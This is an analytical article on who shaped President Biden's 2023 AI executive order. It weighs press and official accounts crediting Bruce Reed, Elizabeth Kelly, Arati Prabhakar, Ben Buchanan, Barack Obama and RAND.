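# Was Bruce Reed the architect of Biden's AI executive order?

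## What was the order, and how was it written?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was the broadest action the US government had taken on artificial intelligence up to then. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Bruce Reed was the White House deputy chief of staff for policy from 2021 to 2025. Writers on AI policy often call him the order's architect or driving force, citing 2023 reporting by the Associated Press (AP) and Politico. Many other people in the White House and the agencies also worked on the order.

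### What the order did

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, to make companies report to the government if they were building a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The reporting section gives no official the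 power to block a model's release, so Biden overstated it at the signing ceremony when he said, in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2023), that companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems safe before anyone could use them.

The rest of the order assigned work across the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and red-team testing. Commerce had 240 days to report on watermarking and other ways to label AI-generated content, and then had to turn the report into guidance. Biden told the Attorney General to coordinate the enforcement of civil rights law in cases involving AI and to report on AI in criminal justice. The Labor Department had to publish principles for employers on job losses and workplace monitoring,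 and guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in the AP's *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, gave the deadlines as 90 to 365 days. Most were in that range, but the shortest was 30 days, for a board that funds government technology projects, and the longest was 540 days, for four new research institutes. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office and three months before the last deadline.

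### The usual route to a signature

The formal procedure for executive orders comes from Executive Order 11030, which President John F. Kennedy signed in 1962. The office or agency that wants an order sends a draft to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) with a letter explaining its purpose and effect. OMB staff circulate the draft to the departments that would have to act on it and collect their objections. The Attorney General then reviews the text for form and legality, though in practice lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel do this work. The Office of the Federal Register checks the draft for errors before it goes to the president. If the OMB director or the Attorney General disapproves, the draft can still go to the president, but only with the reasons attached.

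Large executive orders often begin inside the White House, and much of the bargaining happens before the formal steps. A policy council, such as the National Economic Council (NEC) or the National Security Council (NSC), may take the lead, and its staff write the first draft. Lawyers in the White House Counsel's office look for statutes that support what the president wants to do. Agency officials argue over the wording because each "shall" requires them to commit staff and money. Disputes that staff cannot settle go to cabinet members, the chief of staff or the president. The published order has only the president's signature and does not list its drafters.

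These reviewers had a lot to check in Biden's AI order. It assigned tasks to most of the cabinet and relied on more than one statute. Besides the Defense Production Act, Biden invoked emergency economic powers to support rules on foreign customers who rent American computing power to train models. The wording also varies with the president's authority over each agency. Cabinet secretaries "shall" act, but the order only "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency, to consider using its powers over competition in AI. The IAPP's *White House preps a bridge to AI regulation* reports that before the signing, Deputy National Security Adviser Anne Neuberger told a Chamber of Commerce event that the order pushed boundaries while staying within the law. One official could have chosen the order's goals, but it is hard to believe that one official worked out all of its wording.

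### From the Blueprint to the signing

Some of the order's ideas were already a year old when Biden signed it. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice when an automated system is in use, and access to a human alternative. These were recommendations without legal force, as lawyers at Crowell & Moring explained in *Navigating the AI Landscape* (2023). In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. Several people who advised the White House on AI policy later told CNN that, even after the Blueprint, they had worried that the administration was giving AI too little attention.

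On 4 April 2023, Biden met privately with the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to discuss AI, as Ambrose reported in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (2023). Early that month, Biden also reminded his staff that AI should be a top priority, at an Oval Office meeting where an aide typed prompts into ChatGPT for him. *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, by CNN's Jeremy Diamond, reports that chief of staff Jeff Zients, Reed and the OSTP director, Arati Prabhakar, were at that meeting.

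In April, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, also published a detailed call for an order. In *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, its analyst Adam Conner (2023) urged Biden to issue one immediately and center it on the Blueprint. Several of his proposals resemble parts of the final order. Conner wanted a White House council on AI, a national plan for job losses, a study of how to track the hardware behind large models, and an assessment of the most dangerous systems. Biden's order created a council, commissioned two reports on AI and employment, required owners of large computing clusters to report them, and ordered studies of how AI could help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Conner wanted three White House offices, including OSTP and the NEC, to chair the council jointly, but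 Biden gave the chair to the deputy chief of staff for policy.

So these ideas were circulating six months before the signing. The drafters may not have taken them from Conner, because he was collecting proposals as well as making them. He attributed the idea of tracking chips and computing clusters to other experts, and he quoted a federal advisory committee that already wanted agencies to adopt NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

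Meanwhile, on 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and Biden dropped by. The White House (2023) listed ten officials at the meeting, including Harris, Zients, Reed, Prabhakar, national security adviser Jake Sullivan, NEC director Lael Brainard, domestic policy adviser Susan Rice, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House Counsel Stuart Delery. Most of the White House offices that would normally have a say in an executive order were therefore represented five months before this one was finalized, though the two formal reviewers, OMB and the Justice Department, were not.

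On 20 June Biden met eight outside experts in San Francisco, several of them prominent critics of the technology industry. Harris met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders in July. Then, on 21 July, seven companies made voluntary commitments to test their systems before release, share information about risks and develop watermarking or similar tools. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the accompanying White House fact sheet, said the administration was "currently developing an executive order". Eight more companies signed up on 12 September. The order covered the same subjects, but it required developers of the largest models to disclose their test results to the government.

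Work on some kind of order had started before July. In June, officials told Diamond that they were preparing several policy actions for the summer, including executive orders. They missed that target. OMB's guidance on the government's own use of AI was also due in the summer and had still not appeared by 10 October, according to Crowell & Moring.

In August Prabhakar said at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, that the administration was speeding up. She told a reporter for CyberScoop's *White House is fast-tracking executive order on artificial intelligence* that the work was "a completely different process", not just a faster version of the normal one. Staff may therefore have merged or reordered some steps of the textbook procedure. She did not describe a small group writing in private, though, and was encouraged that departments and agencies were "really stepping up". Later that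 month she again promised quick action in an AP interview, published as Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023).

Biden met the science council again on 27 September and promised action on AI that fall, according to WDAY Radio's *President Biden discusses importance of AI in science and technology meeting*. On 2 October he put AI on the agenda of a Cabinet meeting. He said in *Remarks Prior to a Cabinet Meeting* (2023) that the Cabinet had also discussed it "last meeting." This fits Boak and O'Brien's count of two Cabinet discussions and two science-council discussions before the signing. Zients told the AP that Biden had instructed his staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace."

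At the same time, labor and civil rights groups were pressing the White House to address harms AI was already causing, and they got part of what they wanted. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on AI principles in the administration, told the AP that police and border agencies' use of AI was one of the hardest questions inside the government. The European Union was about to ban real-time facial recognition in public places, while Biden's order asked the Attorney General for a report on AI in criminal justice and for recommended practices. Some activists had hoped for stronger language.

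Biden and his aides met in the Oval Office on Thursday 26 October for a final review of the order. They had set aside 30 minutes but took 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine, the Israel-Hamas war and the choice of a new House speaker. The extra time suggests that Biden was probably doing more than approving a finished text, although the AP did not report what he changed, if anything. He signed the order four days later, two days before an international summit on AI safety opened in Britain. In his speech he thanked Harris, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and the companies, but did not name any White House aide.

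### Which office ran the work

The clearest official statements on how the order was written date from 20 June 2023, the day of the San Francisco meeting, and point to the chief of staff's office. The AP's Boak (2023), in *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs to debate the future*, cited the White House in reporting that the office of Zients, the chief of staff, was developing a set of federal actions on AI for the coming weeks. The Hill quoted an official as saying that Zients "is overseeing a process to rapidly develop decisive actions", and the press office repeated the line a day later in *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers in San Franscisco, California* (2023). MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI* carried another passage from the official's announcement, which said that White House principals were meeting two or three times a week, on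 top of daily work across the White House and the agencies.

These three reports probably amount to one piece of evidence, because they all seem to draw on the same announcement. Diamond, who had interviewed Zients and Prabhakar, adds some independent evidence. He too described the chief of staff's office as steering the meetings, which had been going on since earlier in the spring. He also reported work elsewhere, with OMB writing the guidance for agencies and Sullivan's team developing cybersecurity policy and talking to the other G7 governments.

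Reed was one of Zients' deputies, so he could easily have run the process day to day if it was run from the chief of staff's office, but the June statements do not name him. They also describe AI policy as a whole, including the company commitments then under negotiation, at a time when officials still spoke of several executive orders. They are good evidence of which office was handling the work in early summer, but weaker evidence of who was in charge of the final text in October.

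### Five meanings of "architect"

"Architect" of this order could mean at least five things, and a person could fit one meaning without fitting the others.

Setting the aims means deciding what the order should achieve, such as requiring developers to disclose their safety tests, or covering worker protections as well as measures against biological weapons. Evidence of who set them could come from early memos or from testimony about who proposed what. Nobody could claim all of the aims, since some came from the Blueprint and others were public before the drafting was far along.

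Persuading the president was a separate achievement. By the autumn Biden was telling his staff to hurry, so anyone who persuaded him to take AI seriously must have done so earlier, most likely in the spring. He may also have been persuaded partly by events, especially the arrival of ChatGPT.

Running the process means calling meetings, setting deadlines, settling disputes between agencies and choosing what goes to the president for a decision. Someone can do this well without originating any provisions, but settling the disputes still gives them a large say in which provisions survive.

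The order runs to more than 35 pages of definitions, legal citations and instructions to named officials. The people who draft such passages are usually policy staff and lawyers whom reporters seldom interview. A senior official may edit their drafts closely or read little more than a summary.

Biden left most of the work of carrying out the order to the departments and created a White House AI Council, chaired by the holder of Reed's post, to coordinate it. That role doesn't show that Reed designed the order, because it concerns work done after Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and a president can assign the execution of an order to someone who had little to do with its design.

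## What did the 2023 reporting say about Bruce Reed?

Bruce Reed had worked in the White House on and off for thirty years when Biden signed the order. He was President Bill Clinton's domestic policy adviser in the late 1990s, and chief of staff to Biden, then vice president, from 2011 to 2013. From 2015 to 2020 he advised Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films and technology for parents. He was also a lead negotiator on California's 2018 consumer privacy law, according to *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025), Common Sense Media's press release announcing his return. He advised Biden's 2020 campaign on technology before becoming deputy chief of staff.

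That job covered all kinds of policy, including the State of the Union address, so Reed would probably have had some part in any executive order this large. To justify the word "architect", a reporter would need to show that he did more on this order than his job required.

### The AP story

The AP published its main story on the order in at least two versions on the day of the signing. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), which Fortune posted at 6:11 a.m. Eastern time, previewed the signing. By 5:29 p.m., PBS had a version that covered the ceremony.

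Reed gave the AP an interview, and his quotations are the same in both versions. He said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by AI. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, read bad poetry by a chatbot, and heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into a whole fake conversation. Reed also described watching *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden was not worried about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

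Neither version contains the words "architect" or "driving force", and Boak and O'Brien did not report that Reed proposed, drafted or managed anything. Citing Zients, they attributed the urgency to Biden. Their account of this changed slightly during the day. In the preview, Zients recalled Biden telling his staff to move quickly on AI. In the later version, Boak and O'Brien wrote that Biden gave the instruction while his staff were formulating the order.

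The two reporters traced part of the order to a particular person only in the preview, where they named Biden. They wrote that the prospect of fake images and sounds led him to prioritize labeling and watermarking. He also wanted to stop scammers from phoning older people in the cloned voice of a relative. This can't be the whole origin of those provisions, because the companies had already promised in July to work on watermarking. Still, it is the closest the AP came to explaining why a provision was in the order.

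The preview also gave more detail on how Biden learned about AI. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist talked to him about using AI to explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme floods. In June, he told civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. Boak and O'Brien did not mention Reed in any of these scenes. They dropped the scenes from the later version and included Biden's remarks at the ceremony and a comment from a digital rights advocate instead.

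The AP story is good evidence that Reed was close to Biden and knew what worried him. He was at Camp David for the film and could describe what Biden had seen and heard over several months. He was also one of the order's public spokesmen. Tech.co's *White House Gets “Aggressive” on AI With First Executive Order* quoted him as calling it the "strongest set of actions" that any government had taken on the risks of AI. However, a senior aide can promote a policy that other people designed.

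The AP story doesn't describe Reed's own work, but that isn't strong evidence against his being the architect either. Aides who give interviews about a president's decision normally credit the president, so Reed had good reason to talk about Biden's curiosity rather than his own memos. The story doesn't settle whether Reed was the architect.

Other AP stories from 2023 don't obviously give Reed more credit. In its June story on Biden's meeting with AI experts in San Francisco, the AP named Zients's office as the place where the work was happening. *White House unveils new efforts to guide federally backed research* (Madhani, 2023) covered changes to the government's research strategy in May, more than five months before the signing. The AP published other stories on AI that year, and one of them may give Reed more credit than its report on the signing does, though that report is the natural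 place to look for it.

### How the film anecdote grew

Reed joked that if Biden had not been worried before seeing the film, he would have been afterwards. Within days, several outlets had turned this conditional remark into a claim about why the order existed.

The day after the signing, IT Brew (2023) followed the AP story fairly closely. It reported that Biden's concern had been building for months and that voice cloning and fake images of himself particularly bothered him. It attributed the "months" to Reed, but in the AP story the reporters mention months of meetings in their own words.

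On 1 November, Hagy and Jones (2023) focused on the film in an article for Fortune. *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* said the film's villain "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Their evidence was Reed's quotation to the AP, which doesn't support the claim. Further down, they acknowledged that the order was months in the making, that Biden was alarmed before he saw the film, and that it was unclear when he had watched it.

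The Blaze, a conservative outlet, attributed the claim to Biden himself in *Villain in action movie helped prompt Joe Biden's latest executive order*, writing that he had said the villain further inspired him to issue the order. It also wrongly called Reed chief of staff, which was Zients's job. Its source was again the AP, which attributed the remark to Reed and reported no comment from Biden about the film.

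The dates make it implausible that the film prompted the order. Hagy and Jones put its premiere on 12 July 2023, and the White House was already preparing executive orders on AI in June. Unless Biden saw the film well before its release, he watched it after the work had begun. It may have added to his worries, as Reed suggested.

The quotation changed within two days as each outlet relied on the same AP interview and added a little of its own. This doesn't directly affect Reed's claim to credit, but the claim that the AP called him the order's driving force could easily have arisen in the same way, from his prominence in a story that describes someone else's motives.

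### Politico's headline and other early credit

Politico gave Reed much more prominence. On 2 November 2023, three days after the signing, Politico Magazine published a profile of him headlined "Biden's Elusive AI Whisperer Finally Goes On the Record. Here's His Warning." This assessment is based only on the headline and date, not on the article's text.

The phrase "AI Whisperer" in Politico's headline suggests that Reed advised Biden closely on AI. But editors usually write headlines and have to summarize a complicated job in a few words. The headline also doesn't mention the order, and an aide can advise a president closely without designing or managing an order. Still, Politico, a national news organization that covers the White House closely, chose to single out Reed in the week of the signing. Someone who cites Politico to call Reed the architect would need support from the article itself.

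In early November, Strether (2023), in *Biden's Weak and Patchy Executive Order "Regulating" AI*, wrote on the blog Naked Capitalism that the order's history was "already disputed", with some sources crediting Reed and others crediting former President Barack Obama. Strether was reviewing press coverage and did no reporting on how the order was made, so the post is evidence that accounts differed, but not of which was right. The post also quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who thought the order read like the work of a large committee and had "no clear owner". Sinofsky was judging from the text, and one person could still have been in charge of such a committee.

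A 2023 NBC News report, as relayed by The Blaze, also placed Reed near the center of work on the order. Aides to Biden and Obama said that Obama gave his input on the order through Zients, Reed and Sullivan. This account is useful because it comes from people other than Reed and concerns the order itself, but the aides did not rank the three officials.

### The AI Council

People who credit Reed with the order can also point to his chairmanship of the White House AI Council, which the order created in section 12 (text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site). That section does not name Reed but gives the chair to the "Assistant to the President and Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy", which was his post. A successor would have inherited the chair, but Reed stayed until the end of Biden's term and was the only person to chair the council.

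Reed had a substantial coordinating role as chair of the council, whose 28 other listed members included most of the Cabinet, the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The chair could invite other agencies, including independent regulators, and set up subgroups. Biden also told Reed's office to convene a task force within 45 days to speed up the hiring of AI specialists across the government. But he gave another coordinating role to the OMB director, who chaired a separate council on agencies' own use of AI, with the OSTP director as vice chair.

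On 29 January 2024, the White House announced that Reed would convene the council that day to review the first three months. Agencies reported finishing all tasks with a 90-day deadline. The Commerce Department had begun requiring safety test results from developers of the most powerful systems, and nine agencies had assessed the risks of AI in critical infrastructure such as the electric grid. The hiring task force was leading a drive to recruit data scientists.

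All of this work was to carry out the order. The council did not exist until Biden signed the order, so it could not have written it, although its duties included the "formulation" of AI policy.

Reed's role as chair reasonably suggests that he also had a large role in the drafting. An official who already knew the agencies' tasks and had settled disputes over them was the obvious choice to make the agencies meet their deadlines. If Biden chose Reed's office for that reason, Reed was probably running much of the process before October. But Biden could also have chosen the office because it was senior enough to summon Cabinet secretaries and did not belong to any one policy council. The text of the order fits either explanation.

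### "AI Whisperer" and later descriptions

People credited Reed more routinely after he left government. In March 2025 Common Sense Media hired him to run its AI work and called him the "White House AI Chief", which was never his title. In its announcement, it repeated Politico's nickname for him, "AI Whisperer", and said he had "led a government-wide policy effort" that produced both the companies' voluntary commitments and the executive order. It cited Politico for the nickname but gave no source for the claim that he led the effort. An employer announcing a senior hire is also unlikely to dwell on how many other people were involved.

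By May 2026 the two claims had merged. In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, Hendrix (2026), who edits the news site Tech Policy Press, introduced an interview with Reed by writing that Politico had called him the "AI Whisperer" for leading the order and securing the commitments. This attributed the claim about Reed's leadership to Politico, along with the nickname. Later in the conversation, Hendrix described Reed more cautiously, as having a reputation for "essentially helping coordinate a response to AI".

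Reed did not claim in that interview to have written the order. He said "we" had put in place the safeguards on the most powerful models, and that the companies had agreed to all of them voluntarily. That description fits the July 2023 commitments better than the order, which made reporting compulsory.

Two shorter biographies give no source for his role. Tech Policy Press' contributor note, *Bruce Reed*, states that he "oversaw national AI policy" at the White House. Sidecar, in notes for a podcast with Reed, repeated the nickname without mentioning Politico and credited him with "advancing" the order. Sidecar's wording is so close to the Common Sense Media announcement, down to the count of 17 State of the Union addresses, that it probably came from there. These descriptions therefore add little independent support to one another. Hendrix also noted that Time had listed Reed among the 100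 most influential people in AI in 2025, but that reflects a judgment of his standing and doesn't show who drafted the order.

None of these four descriptions contains the word "architect". Their verbs, "led", "oversaw" and "advancing", fit someone who ran a process at least as well as someone who designed its result. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Reed used the phrase "driving force" in a February 2024 statement to describe Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic aide.

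## Who else was credited with the order?

### Elizabeth Kelly

Reed called Kelly "a driving force" behind the order in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, a February 2024 Commerce Department press release. In the same release, Kelly's boss, NEC director Lael Brainard, called her "a key contributor to the design and implementation" of the order. Kelly had been special assistant to the president for economic policy at the NEC and was leaving the White House to become the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST for testing advanced AI models.

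The department was more precise in its own summary of Kelly's career, crediting her with driving the order's "domestic components" and listing competition, privacy, and support for workers and consumers. It did not mention the reporting rules for developers of the largest models, or the studies of AI and biological weapons. Someone else probably led the work on those provisions, since the department was introducing Kelly as the head of a safety institute and had every reason to mention them if she had done much of that work.

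The AP went further and reported that Kelly played "an integral role in drafting" the order, attributing this to the Commerce Department. That phrase isn't in the press release on the department's website, so it may be the AP's paraphrase of "driving force", which is general praise rather than a claim about who wrote the text.

Other evidence supports the drafting claim, though. An administration official told TIME that Kelly had worked on the order from the beginning. In September 2024 the magazine named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI, and NIST's *TIME Recognizes Elizabeth Kelly as one of the 100 most influential people* (2024) listed among the reasons that she was "one of the lead drafters". Kelly described her role similarly at a think tank event that July. According to the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she began to say "I was the" and corrected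 herself to "one of the driving forces".

All this praise comes from Kelly, her colleagues or her employers, and much of it dates from her appointment, when people tend to be generous. But the speakers worked in different offices and broadly agree. Reed's statement is especially useful because other people were already giving him the credit. He called Kelly "a" driving force, which allows for others, including himself, so he evidently didn't think of the order as one person's work. Kelly therefore has a good claim to have drafted much of the order's domestic policy, and perhaps to have set some of the order's aims.

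Brainard's part is harder to judge. Kelly's proposals on competition and workers probably went through her, and she attended the May 2023 meeting with the companies' chief executives. In the press release, however, she credited Kelly and not herself.

### Arati Prabhakar

The case for Prabhakar is that she helped persuade the president. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024), an interview for Wired, describes how she took a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 and showed Biden what AI could do.

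Biden began by asking ChatGPT about a lawsuit between New Jersey and his home state of Delaware, according to Quartz's summary of the interview. He and Prabhakar asked the chatbot to explain the case to a first grader, and its answer began with "OK, kiddo". Then they had it write a Supreme Court brief, which Prabhakar thought read like formal legal analysis. An image generator produced a picture of Biden's dog, Commander, behind the Oval Office desk. Biden already knew about the technology, but Prabhakar recalled that his first reaction was, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that."

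Prabhakar described more of the conversation to Harry Booth, who wrote TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) for the same list that included Kelly. She said Biden quickly moved on to how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were, and "then we were off to the races". Booth concluded that the order "might not have happened" without her.

Accounts of the date differ slightly. In an ABC News article, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, Landers and Barr (2023) put a ChatGPT demonstration in April, as Diamond did for CNN. Biden chose the New Jersey lawsuit because he had just given the National Medal of Arts to Bruce Springsteen, who comes from that state. He presented the medal on 21 March, so the meeting probably took place in late March or early April. Diamond also put Reed and Zients in the room. If he was describing the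 same meeting, Prabhakar was not the only adviser there who could have turned Biden's interest into a policy.

Booth's conclusion goes well beyond this evidence. Levy explained that it fell to Prabhakar to show Biden the technology because she ran OSTP. Another science adviser would probably have done the same, since ChatGPT was already famous and the White House was under pressure to respond. Booth also wrote that Prabhakar's work "really started" after Biden issued the order, which would be odd if she had made the order happen. The demonstration may well have made Biden more determined, but it doesn't show who chose what went into the order.

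In a June 2024 interview with the editor of Tech Policy Press, Prabhakar said that Biden and Harris had done "a lot of work" and "put out" the order, and did not claim it for herself (Hendrix 2024, *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*). This is weak evidence about her role, just as Reed's modesty in his AP interview is weak evidence about his.

Her office also influenced the order's aims before she arrived. Shivaram (2024) reported for NPR, in *Biden's legacy on AI policy*, that Alondra Nelson, who led OSTP before her, oversaw the early work on what became the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Nelson left the White House before Biden's staff began preparing the order. But the Blueprint already covered several of the order's concerns, including discrimination and privacy, so Nelson has some claim to credit for its aims.

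### Ben Buchanan

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor, joined the White House in 2021 and became its special adviser for AI in June 2023. Officials were already preparing executive orders by then, so he can't have started the work as special adviser, though he could have contributed to it in his earlier White House job.

In June 2024, he said on the Washington AI Network's podcast *Exclusive Interview* that the order "built on" the companies' voluntary commitments. He usually said "we" when describing this work, and he called Kelly "a key partner in the executive order".

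In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan claimed more credit for limits on chip exports to China than for the order. He and a few colleagues had arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI, and they spent two years getting the limits into place. He said "I get no credit" for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories.

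His ideas do fit the order's reporting rules, which the Commerce Department left out of its account of Kelly's work. In 2020 he argued in Foreign Affairs that policymakers should pay attention to computing power rather than data, and the rules also rely on computing power. He may have pressed for them, but other experts were making similar proposals by 2023, so the resemblance doesn't show that he wrote the rules.

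Buchanan told ChinaTalk that in one of his later White House roles he worked with the chief of staff's office and had more control over domestic policy. Recruitment was one priority in that role, and he estimated that the administration hired more than a thousand people across many agencies in 2023 and 2024. Some of that hiring was to carry out the order.

Buchanan also gave a rare account of Reed from a colleague who worked on the policy. When the interviewer asked what he would have done with more political protection, Buchanan answered that Sullivan, Reed and Biden had given his team "top cover at every turn". He was talking about AI policy broadly, including chips, and not only about the order. Still, the remark suggests that Reed defended the specialists' work within the government, which is closer to running the process than to drafting the order.

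### Barack Obama

Four days after the signing, aides to both presidents told reporters that Obama had been advising the White House on AI for months. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023) reported that Biden and Obama had discussed AI in 2022 and that Biden asked for help with the order in June 2023, first by phone and then over lunch. At Biden's request, Obama joined several conversations with Zients, Reed and Sullivan. The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*, which summarized NBC's report, said this was the first time Biden had sought his help on a major policy.

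Obama also talked to technology executives, advocates, academics and Senator Schumer. An aide told Landers and Barr that Obama pressed the executives to think about bias and discrimination as well as national security. Zients called his advice "critical to our aggressive strategy".

Landers and Barr wrote that Obama "helped draft" the policy, but the activities they described were meetings and conversations, none of which involved writing the order. His most concrete contribution was to the voluntary commitments. Aides said he helped lay the groundwork for companies to agree to tests of their models before release. His concern about discrimination was already in the Blueprint. Obama probably reinforced some of the order's aims and helped win support for them. Biden already wanted action on AI when he asked for help, so Obama was not the one who persuaded him in the spring.

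The aides had reasons to present the two presidents as partners. Obama's staff could share credit for a popular initiative, and Biden's could show that a respected predecessor agreed with him. But the story could also hurt Biden, whose opponents were already suggesting that other people ran his presidency. That may be why a White House official told ABC that Biden was involved "at every turn" in the drafting.

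Some commentators claimed a much larger role for Obama. In *Obama Quietly Advised White House On Artificial Intelligence, Aides Say*, published on the Christian site Worthy News, Bos wrote that Obama's role was fueling concerns about a "third-term shadow government". He attributed these concerns to unnamed critics, but later wrote in his own voice of Obama "running key White House policies". His evidence was the NBC report that Biden had asked Obama to approach companies and hold video calls with senior officials, neither of which gave Obama any power over the order.

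The aides' account also resolves much of what Strether had treated as a dispute over whether to credit Reed or Obama. Reed was one of the three officials Obama advised, and both men could have influenced the order in different ways.

### Donors and outside experts

Republican critics were more concerned about who paid the experts. In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities, nonprofits and some other organizations lend staff to the government while continuing to pay them. In his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he noted that agencies had met all of the order's 180-day deadlines but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs, and he asked who had done the work.

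Cruz suspected that staff on loan from groups with technology industry donors were responsible for the order. He cited press reports that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz were funding such placements. From this he concluded that AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside".

His hiring figures are weak evidence for that. The letter lists other ways agencies could have met the deadlines, such as pausing other projects or giving existing employees more work. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release about the letters, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding*, replaced those alternatives with an ellipsis and left only the borrowed staff. Cruz had a stronger case on transparency. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) pointed out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had found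 in 2022 that the government did not know how often agencies used this law. In any case, these letters were about people who carried out the order after Biden signed it.

In a September 2024 letter to Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, Cruz wrote that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting the order, particularly section 4, which contains the reporting rules for large models (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He relied mainly on a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts. He added that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee.

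By Cruz's own account, RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. Hiday also defended this as RAND's normal business of researching important topics and sharing the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). The disagreement is therefore over how much RAND wrote and how much of that is in the final order.

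The six matching recommendations don't settle what role RAND played. The RAND official testified on 19 September 2023, less than six weeks before the signing, and may have been recommending ideas that were already in the draft. Cruz was an unreliable guide to section 4. He called it a plan to control speech and said it let officials monitor every company that was considering an AI model, when the reporting rules covered only very large models and computing clusters. But his account of RAND's role is plausible. It rests on Politico's reporting and RAND's own admission, and an outside draft would have been useful to a White House with few technical specialists and little time. Landers and Barr reported that two other contributors to the security provisions, the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, took the lead on national security recommendations. White House officials still had to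 decide which proposals to accept.

A later Washington Examiner investigation, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), concerned Buchanan and drew on records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, used the personnel law to bring in Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown research center Matheny had founded. Almost all of the center's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife. Moskovitz was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep limits on chip exports.

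Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. According to the records, the government reimbursed Georgetown each month for his salary and benefits, so donors were not ultimately paying for his White House work. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

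These records concern Buchanan's hiring, and the policy at issue was chip exports. Matheny left the White House more than a year before Biden signed the order. The article quotes the news site Semafor, which called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions, so the phrase is not evidence about who designed the order.

The Daily Beast reports that Kelly now works at Anthropic, as does Tarun Chhabra, one of Buchanan's former White House colleagues. Neither worked there when Biden signed the order, and their later jobs don't show who wrote it, though critics may see them as further evidence of close ties between the administration and the company.

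### Thirty-five former staff

Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet, looked into what 35 former Biden staff whose work had involved AI policy, and 10 people from an office in the Defense Department, did next. It referred to the policy's "authors," plural. Its list covers four years of work on AI, from chips to diplomacy, so some of the 35 may have had nothing to do with the order. The list would also leave out any career lawyers and agency officials who worked on the text and stayed in government after Biden left.
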